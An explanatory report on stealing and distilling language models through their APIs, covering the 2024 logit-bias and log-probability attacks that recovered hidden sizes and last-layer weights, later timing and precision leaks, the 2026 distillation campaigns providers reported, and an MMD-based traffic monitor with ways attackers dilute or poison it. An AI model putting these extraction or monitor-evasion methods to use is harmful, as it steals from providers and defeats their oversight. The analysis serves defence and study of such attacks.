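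The theorem implies much less about any particular service. In the 2021 construction, normal queries are strings of independent random bits. Real customers of an image classifier send photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a stream of random bits would stand out immediately. Karchmer extended the attack to inputs that are still independent but have other frequencies, though only for models that depend on very few of their inputs. The attack may also be impractical, because a polynomial number of queries can still be more than a provider would allow one customer to send. Most attackers use published tools, which these detectors often catch.

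The same theory shows when monitoring could give real security. Some models are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn for an attacker who chooses the queries. If a monitor could force every client to behave like one who sends only random queries, it would protect such a model completely. If a model can be learned from ordinary examples, even a perfect monitor wouldn't help, because the attacker could behave like a customer. Most commercial classifiers probably belong to this second group, since their owners trained them on ordinary examples. To protect them, a provider has to limit how many answers each customer gets, or use evidence that the theorem leaves out, such as who owns an account and how they pay.

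## 2024: token probabilities that exposed the inside of language models

Before 2024, attackers had recovered exact weights only from small models. That March, two research groups independently extracted precise details of commercial language models through their APIs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, copied the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both groups combined two options that the API offered every customer. One returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

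### From the hidden vector to the logits

A language model condenses the text it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer turns this vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden vector, and every token has its own row of weights:

**z = W × h**

Here h is the hidden vector, W is the table of weights and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One of the LLaMA models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. It can't produce every possible list of 32,000 logits, because 4,096 numbers determine the whole list.

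Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. An attacker sends it four prompts, for which the hidden vectors happen to be (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −1):

| Token | Weights (secret) | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| rain | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| sun | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
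| snow | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The attacker sees only the logits. Column C is the sum of columns A and B, and column D is twice column A minus column B. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of A and B. The rank of the matrix is the number of columns left after removing all such mixtures. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker learns that the hidden vector has two entries.

The attacker can also use columns A and B as the weights of a working last layer. If "tea" gets the weights (2, 1), "milk" gets (1, 3) and so on, the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) reproduce the table of logits. The attacker therefore knows the model's real weights except for a 2 × 2 matrix that mixes them, which no output can reveal.

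In a real model, rounding errors keep the columns from being exact mixtures. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and look for where the contributions drop sharply to almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them the estimated hidden size was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because eleven directions were too weak to show up at the model's normal precision.

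### How two options leaked together

No commercial API returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. The attack needs only these differences, but a customer would normally never see log-probabilities for the other 100,000 or so tokens.

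The second option, called logit bias, let customers add a value between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers used it to ban words or to restrict answers to a few labels. But they could also use it to lift any token into the top five, and the API would then report that token's log-probability.

If "yes" has a logit of 10 and "zebra" has a logit of 2, adding a bias of 100 raises "zebra" to 102. The API then reports log-probabilities of about 0 for "zebra" and −92 for "yes". Subtracting the bias of 100 from the gap of 92 gives −8, so the original logit of "zebra" was 8 below that of "yes". Each request can measure four tokens this way, because the fifth reported log-probability is needed for the comparison token. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests.

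OpenAI's API accidentally made this harder because it returned slightly different probabilities for the same request at different times. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that copies of the model were running on different hardware. They could tell which copy had answered from one more unbiased token. They estimated that getting a full list of token probabilities would take 133,000 requests with four copies.

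### What the two groups recovered

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

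OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the weights themselves only for ada and babbage. After correcting for the unknown mixing matrix, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The contributions of successive directions dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Since designers usually choose powers of two, they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number of parameters for each token. The guess is plausible,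 but the two papers don't settle whether it was right, because the confirmed sizes that OpenAI withheld belong to other versions.

The two groups agree on the mathematics and on how the API leaked, but disagree about whether providers should fix the leak. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability, while Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep it because customers can use the same measurements to check what a provider is running. For example, if the logits change but the space they lie in does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

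### What stayed hidden

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it holds about 131 million weights, or just under 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below.

An attacker can in theory narrow down the mixing matrix too. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. The ellipse's shape reveals how much the layer stretches each direction, but some rotation always remains unknown. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipse of a model with a hidden vector of 64 numbers. For a vector of d numbers, the number of queries grows as d³ × log d and the computing time as d⁶. Going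 from 64 to 4,096 would multiply the computing time by about 69 billion. They suggest using the ellipse as a signature because nobody without the model's parameters can at present produce outputs that lie on it.

Neither the hidden size nor the last layer gives a rival a working product. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation does. For now distillation seems the greater threat, since it needs only a model's written answers.

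### What OpenAI and Google changed

Both companies changed their APIs before the attack became public. OpenAI kept both options, but a bias no longer affects the reported log-probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer dated the change to 3 March 2024. The customer had been using a large bias to see the probabilities of a few chosen tokens, which no longer worked. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also made the attack impossible or more expensive, but don't describe how.

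OpenAI's change blocked the log-probability attack, but the bias alone still leaks information. With randomness turned off, a model always writes the token with the highest logit. An attacker can vary another token's bias to find the value at which the model switches to it, which equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. Each answer is now only a token, which carries at most about 8 bits if 300 tokens compete. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 requests per logit for 18 bits of precision, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. They calculated that any method would need at least about 3 under similar conditions.

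Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the simplest attack of this kind would cost $16,384 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with $512 with log-probabilities. They also point out that this is a one-time cost. Once someone has mapped the space of possible outputs, anyone with the map can work out a full list of logits from a few thousand of them, just as the logits of "tea" and "milk" determine the other three in the toy model.

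### Remedies and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues discuss most of these remedies:

| Remedy | What it blocks | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove token bias | All the 2024 attacks | Control over which words the model may use |
| Remove log-probabilities | The cheap attacks, but not the slower ones that use bias alone | Confidence scores, and some evaluations and audits |
| Forbid using both in one request | The cheap attacks, which makes extraction about 10 times as expensive | Probabilities for a chosen set of labels |
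| Add noise to the logits | All the attacks, if there is enough noise | Accuracy in every score |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | Measurement of any hidden size above a chosen limit | Heavy use of bias, and some privacy |
| Disguise the hidden size | Measurement of the true size | Almost nothing |

Removing log-probabilities hurts customers, who use them to single out doubtful answers and to test whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it considers 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Without log-probabilities, a customer can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but measuring a probability of 80% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,000 answers instead of one. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes losing a confidence score for answers based on retrieved documents after switching to GPT-5 mini.

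Restricting access to log-probabilities also takes a cheap test away from outside auditors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that they can detect small, unannounced changes to a model by repeatedly requesting the log-probability of a single token.

Returning fewer log-probabilities doesn't help much if customers can still change them with a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that reports only the most likely token's log-probability and lets customers lower other tokens' logits by 1. If the lowered token had a probability of 10%, the top token's probability rises by about 6.7% of its original value. Customers can therefore calculate the lowered token's probability from the size of the rise, even though the API never reported it.

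They suggest replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses. This seems safe only if the list leaves the reported log-probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, banning a token would raise the top token's probability by an amount that again depends on the banned token's probability.

Noise works only if the API adds the same noise each time it receives the same prompt. Otherwise, an attacker could average it away. The small errors from storing weights with fewer bits are not enough to stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues found the same hidden size for a LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

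A limit on biased requests has to keep attackers from collecting more logits per prompt than there are numbers in the model's hidden vector. With five logits per request and a hidden size of 4,096, that means fewer than about 820 requests per prompt. But the provider can't base the limit on the true hidden size, because the limit would then reveal that size. The provider also has to count requests across all accounts, and this shared record could expose what other customers have asked.

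Disguising a model's width, the length of its hidden vector, affects customers less than the other defences. Carlini and colleagues added small random components to GPT-2 Small's hidden vector, which made it look 1,024 numbers long instead of 768. This misleads an attacker without noticeably changing the model's answers.

### Which probabilities providers still return

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which already covers the GPT-6 models, still documents both options. It lists a bias from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, four times as many as in the 2024 attack. According to the page, however, support varies by model, particularly among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

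Many newer models reject requests for log-probabilities. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the GPT-5 series' error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the customer also required the answer to fit a fixed template. The developer wanted log-probabilities and a fixed template together, to get a confidence score for each label in a classification task.

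Google's policy has changed more than once. One customer in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. In July 2025, Google officially introduced the feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted it as a way to see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. By 2026 the feature was missing from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked Google whether this was a bug or deliberate. Customers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until Google switched it off.

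Zhang, Rando and colleagues studied another leak in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. In an accompanying blog post, *precision extraction*, they state that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still exposes log-probabilities, and attribute this to the known attacks. The companies may have had other reasons too, such as hiding reasoning or making distillation harder.

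### What the remaining probabilities reveal

Where APIs still return 20 log-probabilities, a single response can reveal the numerical precision of the model's logits. Each log-probability is a logit minus an unknown constant, which is the same for all 20. Zhang and colleagues try possible constants until all 20 logits are numbers that a given format can represent. For a 16-bit format there are at most 65,536 constants to try, which takes milliseconds. They concluded that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used 16-bit ones. The precision is a minor secret, and adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities hides it completely.

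Log-probabilities also reveal information about the input. In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* used them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot. The method compresses each full list of probabilities to the size of the hidden vector without losing information, relying on the same fact as the 2024 attacks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits are often enough to guess, better than chance, details of the input that the user didn't ask about.

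The strictest format that still includes a probability gives only the log-probability of the token the model wrote. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is enough to estimate the hidden size without any token bias. Its attack, NightVision, uses strings of unusual characters as prompts, because the model's next-token probabilities are then spread over many tokens and its output varies. The attack repeats each prompt until a large set of the same tokens has appeared after nearly every prompt. The log-probabilities of these shared tokens form a matrix like the one in the toy example.

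On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. The attack used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as one with token bias, typically about 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The largest runs sent 20,000 prompts up to a million times each, so a limit on requests per customer should stop the attack unless the attacker has a huge number of accounts.

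NightVision also measures how long the model takes to start answering. For long prompts, the time T grows roughly as

**T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α**

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the hidden size. Ellis and colleagues estimated the constants α and β from open models and then solved for L. With the number of layers and the hidden size, they could also estimate the total number of parameters. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, both estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the attacker knew the correct hidden size. This part needed only about 10 million tokens and no probabilities at all, so removing fields from the response would not prevent it. But the researchers timed models on systems they controlled, and a commercial service with changing traffic and unknown hardware would probably give less reliable results.

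## 2026: watching language model traffic for copying campaigns

A company that wants to copy a language model's abilities can train its own model on that model's answers to ordinary tasks. Monitors for image classifiers could often recognise attackers by the random noise or altered photographs they sent. A request to fix a bug or explain a proof contains no such clue, because companies collecting training data and ordinary customers both want good answers to realistic tasks.

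Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a typical prompt, which tells Claude, Anthropic's language model, to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any office worker might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

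People who distil a rival's model ask it to criticise a draft, grade answers or write practice problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that all of these methods also have harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across many requests, which a campaign may have spread over thousands of accounts.

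### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers without permission to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

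| Company accused | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
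| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant could easily reach. The combined traffic was much more distinctive because it concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training, and its prompts were highly repetitive. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

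Later campaigns were larger. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They used more than 25,000 accounts, so the average account sent about 26 requests a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, this campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An account that sends a request every 100 seconds around the clock is much easier to notice than one that sends 26 a day.

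Outsiders can't check most of this because the evidence is in the providers' logs. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions and says that other companies saw the same actors in some cases. Its competitors have made similar accusations. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model. On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign against its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

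### The September advisory

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), took up the accusations in a joint advisory. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Requests reach the models through cloud providers, resellers and the model developers' own APIs, and are automatically rerouted when a provider blocks one route.

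The agencies' account of DeepSeek gives inconsistent dates. They place its distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also state that the data helped to train DeepSeek's R1, whose first version appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain some of this. The inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

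China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The last point is true, and US companies routinely distil their own models, but it doesn't rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

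The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and name three patterns of usage to monitor:

- subscribers who use far more than their subscription fee would normally cover
- new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed
- individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

They also recommend sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less to them.

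These signs depend on request volume, so they work best against a campaign that sends many requests from each account. An account that sends 26 requests a day would show none of them. To catch a campaign that uses such low-volume accounts, a provider has to examine what the requests are about.

### Comparing batches of requests with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong proposed a monitor for detecting copying campaigns in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026). It tests whether a batch of 1,500 requests as a whole differs from the provider's normal traffic, and never judges requests individually. The batch may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

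The monitor first turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that requests about similar things get similar lists. A small, freely available language model does this. The monitor then compares the embeddings of the batch with those of earlier, honest requests. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure that VarDetect applied to pictures, which adds the average similarity within each of two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Liu and colleagues leave out each request's similarity to itself. The similarity k of two embeddings, x and y, is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

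**k(x, y) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)**

The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues set it from the typical distance between honest requests, then average the results for half, one, two and four times that width.

This example uses made-up similarities:

| Incoming batch | Within honest traffic | Within the batch | Between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
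| Honest | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| All from a copying campaign | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| One-tenth from the campaign | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.004 |
| One-twentieth from the campaign | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.3975 | 0.001 |

A copying campaign's requests resemble each other more than honest requests do, so a batch made up entirely of them gets a high score. Mixing in honest requests lowers the score quickly. If a share ρ of the batch is hostile, the expected score is ρ² times that of a fully hostile batch, so a batch that is one-tenth hostile has an expected score only one-hundredth as high.

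The provider can set the alarm threshold without examples of attacks. It repeatedly draws two batches of honest requests and computes the MMD² between them, which is rarely zero because any two samples differ a little. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores. The monitor then compares each incoming batch with 20 different honest batches and raises an alarm if the average score is above the threshold.

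In the tests, this rule flagged 0.3% of honest batches. That is lower than the 5% one might expect, presumably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic. The attackers' requests came from four published methods of copying language models and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension questions and text based on Wikipedia. The honest requests came from real chatbot conversations and from public collections such as film reviews and news articles. The researchers also adapted older monitors to text, including PRADA, which looks at distances between queries, and SEAT, which looks for similar pairs. The table shows the percentage of batches that each monitor flagged:

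| Monitor | Honest batches | One-twentieth hostile | One-tenth hostile | One-quarter hostile | Entirely hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Without the adaptations, the older monitors were useless on text because they flagged honest users about as often as attackers. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%.

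One other method did better than MMD on the most diluted batches, in which 5% of requests were hostile. It measures how far requests lie from the average honest request, allowing for how much honest requests normally vary. It caught 70.5% of these batches, but it also flagged 14.2% of the honest ones.

Hostile traffic is much easier to detect in larger batches. In a test on five of the combinations, a hostile share of one-tenth was detected 4.8% of the time in batches of 100 requests and 93.6% of the time in batches of 1,500. Random differences between honest batches shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of requests, while the signal depends only on the hostile share. Making a batch 15 times as large can therefore expose a hostile share about a quarter the size (1/√15).

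Attackers who adapted to the monitor gained little. In a test with film reviews, Liu and colleagues let attackers choose requests that looked more like normal traffic. When attack requests made up one-twentieth of a batch, detection fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. The monitor still caught every batch in which they made up one-tenth or more. The copies' fidelity also fell, from 78% to about 70%. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attackers might do better.

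The monitor is far more vulnerable to hostile requests in the supposedly honest traffic that it uses for comparison:

| Hostile share of the comparison traffic | Honest batches flagged | One-twentieth hostile, flagged | One-tenth hostile, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If 5% of the comparison traffic is hostile, a batch with the same hostile share looks normal and a clean batch looks unusual. If the US agencies are right that the campaigns began in 2024, a provider can't assume that last year's traffic is a clean comparison. It would need to compare new traffic with requests from customers it has good reason to trust.

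I would expect the 0.3% to rise in real use for another reason as well.

Liu and colleagues drew their honest batches at random from the same collections as the comparison traffic, but a real customer's queries aren't a random sample of a provider's traffic. A law firm that sends only contracts would differ from the average as clearly as an attacker does, and the monitor would presumably flag it every time.

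### Three thousand false alarms a day

Even 0.3% is a high rate for a large service, because nearly all traffic is honest. Suppose a provider checks a million batches a day, of which 100 are hostile. If h is the hostile share of all batches, t the share of hostile batches that the monitor catches and f the false positive rate, then

**Share of alarms that are genuine = h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)**

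With the rates from the tests, this gives:

| Monitor and type of hostile batch | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, entirely hostile | 100 | about 3,000 | 3.2% |
| MMD, one-twentieth hostile | 59 | about 3,000 | 1.9% |
| SEAT, entirely hostile | 100 | about 136,000 | 0.07% |
| PRADA, entirely hostile | 78 | about 73,000 | 0.1% |

If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking all the alarms from the best of these monitors would take about 65 full-time staff. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

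Waiting for repeated alarms helps only if false alarms occur at random. In that case, an honest customer would trigger three in a row about once in 37 million tries. But the law firm with its contracts would trigger one every day. The provider would know little more after three alarms than after one, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

### Linking accounts

The best such evidence comes from the accounts themselves. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of the hostile batches but only 1% of the wrongly flagged ones come from accounts that share a payment card with another flagged account. Keeping only the alarms from those accounts would reduce the 3,100 alarms to 80 genuine and 30 false ones, so nearly three in four would be genuine.

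Linking accounts also makes the content test more powerful. The average account in the February campaigns sent about 670 requests, less than half of a 1,500-request batch. Filling the rest of the batch with requests from unrelated customers dilutes the signal, but if the provider uses requests from linked accounts instead, nearly the whole batch may be hostile. The 3 million requests a day at the peak of the campaign attributed to Alibaba would have filled 2,000 such batches. Among a million batches, that would give 2,000 genuine alarms and 3,000 false ones.

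Anthropic reports that it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It mentions signs such as shared payment methods, identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and related IP addresses. FDINet had already linked accounts in a similar way for image classifiers.

Resellers make linking accounts harder. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Uren describes a grey market around these networks, which are known as transfer stations. Their customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China who want access to American models, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies.

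A company that buys such records doesn't have to send any requests itself. The requests come from real customers and have no repeated template or narrow focus, so checking their content reveals little. The provider can still recognise the reseller's accounts, but it can't tell which conversations will become training data.

Links between accounts can also mislead. Everyone at a university may share an IP address, and a consultancy may pay for many clients' accounts with one card. If a provider treats every shared detail as proof, a chain of such coincidences could connect one bad account to thousands of honest ones.

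### Bans and shared warnings

Providers ban the accounts they find. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on a November announcement by OpenAI, the company removes whole networks of coordinated accounts, banning between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. The number of bans rose markedly in the summer. OpenAI says it wants distillers to get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost.

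许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers.

The number of bans doesn't show how much copying they prevent, since a high number may only mean that distillers replace their accounts quickly. Just Security reports that new accounts took over within hours of Anthropic's bans. When Anthropic removed nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group of accounts. Bans work better if new accounts are expensive, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that resellers had exploited most. But according to Uren, resellers already use false identity documents, and some recruit people in low-income countries to pass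 checks in person.

Providers could make new accounts less useful to copying campaigns by sharing information. A campaign that splits its requests evenly among three companies looks smaller to each, and it can move to another when one blocks it. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities.

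Competition law may limit this cooperation. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying the companies are unsure how much antitrust rules allow them to share. Customers also have some reason to want limits, because if companies exchange lists of suspicious payment details, one provider's false alarm could lock an honest customer out of all the companies' services.

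### Honest customers who look like distillers

Someone who evaluates language models may send thousands of questions about one ability in a fixed template and ask for the reasoning behind each answer. They may also use a new account and send the questions as fast as the provider allows. This matches most of the signs of copying that Anthropic and the US agencies describe. A researcher who has one model grade another's answers looks similar, and a programmer who runs several coding agents all day will use far more than a typical subscriber.

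Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. For an evaluator wrongly suspected of distillation, subtly altered answers may be worse than a ban. If the provider follows the agencies' advice and alters its answers to suspected distillers, the evaluator could unknowingly publish incorrect results about the model. An evaluator who was banned would know about it and could appeal.

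Anthropic's classifier for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许, who doesn't specify whether this is a share of requests, conversations or customers. If it is a share of requests, a developer whose software sends 5,000 a day could have up to five wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that such safeguards block, if the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers. But as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out, honest customers can also pay for an answer they never receive.

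### Inspecting customers' conversations

This monitoring requires a provider to process what its customers write. Embeddings reduce the need for employees to read requests, but someone still has to read the flagged ones to check whether an alarm is genuine. Account information can be just as revealing. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it could presumably identify many honest customers the same way.

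Some systems already monitor every conversation for other kinds of misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the conversation after each of its responses and assign a priority for human review. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, this finds 78% of those that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful.

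Some customers want the provider to store nothing, which conflicts with any monitor that compares requests over time. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic argues that it needs to retain some data to identify misuse, and lists abuse of zero-retention arrangements among the ways state-linked users avoid its controls.

The campaigns themselves also threaten privacy. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent Claude conversations between users and their own models, and trained on its responses. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom had used services that pass requests on to various models. Anthropic found this data by inspecting the traffic, so the monitoring gave one more company access to it.

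### How much the copied answers matter

Whether these costs are worthwhile depends partly on how much distillation helps the companies that do it. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' model development. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, takes a more moderate view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He considers Anthropic's concern about the campaigns it reported in February fair, but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities.

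Lambert regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, probably a small team's experiment. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more. If each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, together they obtained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. He therefore accepts that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could noticeably improve a model.

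But the number of tokens is a crude measure of the benefit. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, so using those answers well is a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, which take up most of the computing power. Lambert considers the Chinese companies very good at this kind of training.

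He also sees that they would still want the answers, because they have too few advanced chips to generate all their own training data and paying for an API lets them use someone else's chips. The advantage is greatest where one model is clearly ahead, as he thought Claude was at long tasks with tools, and it shrinks as other models catch up.

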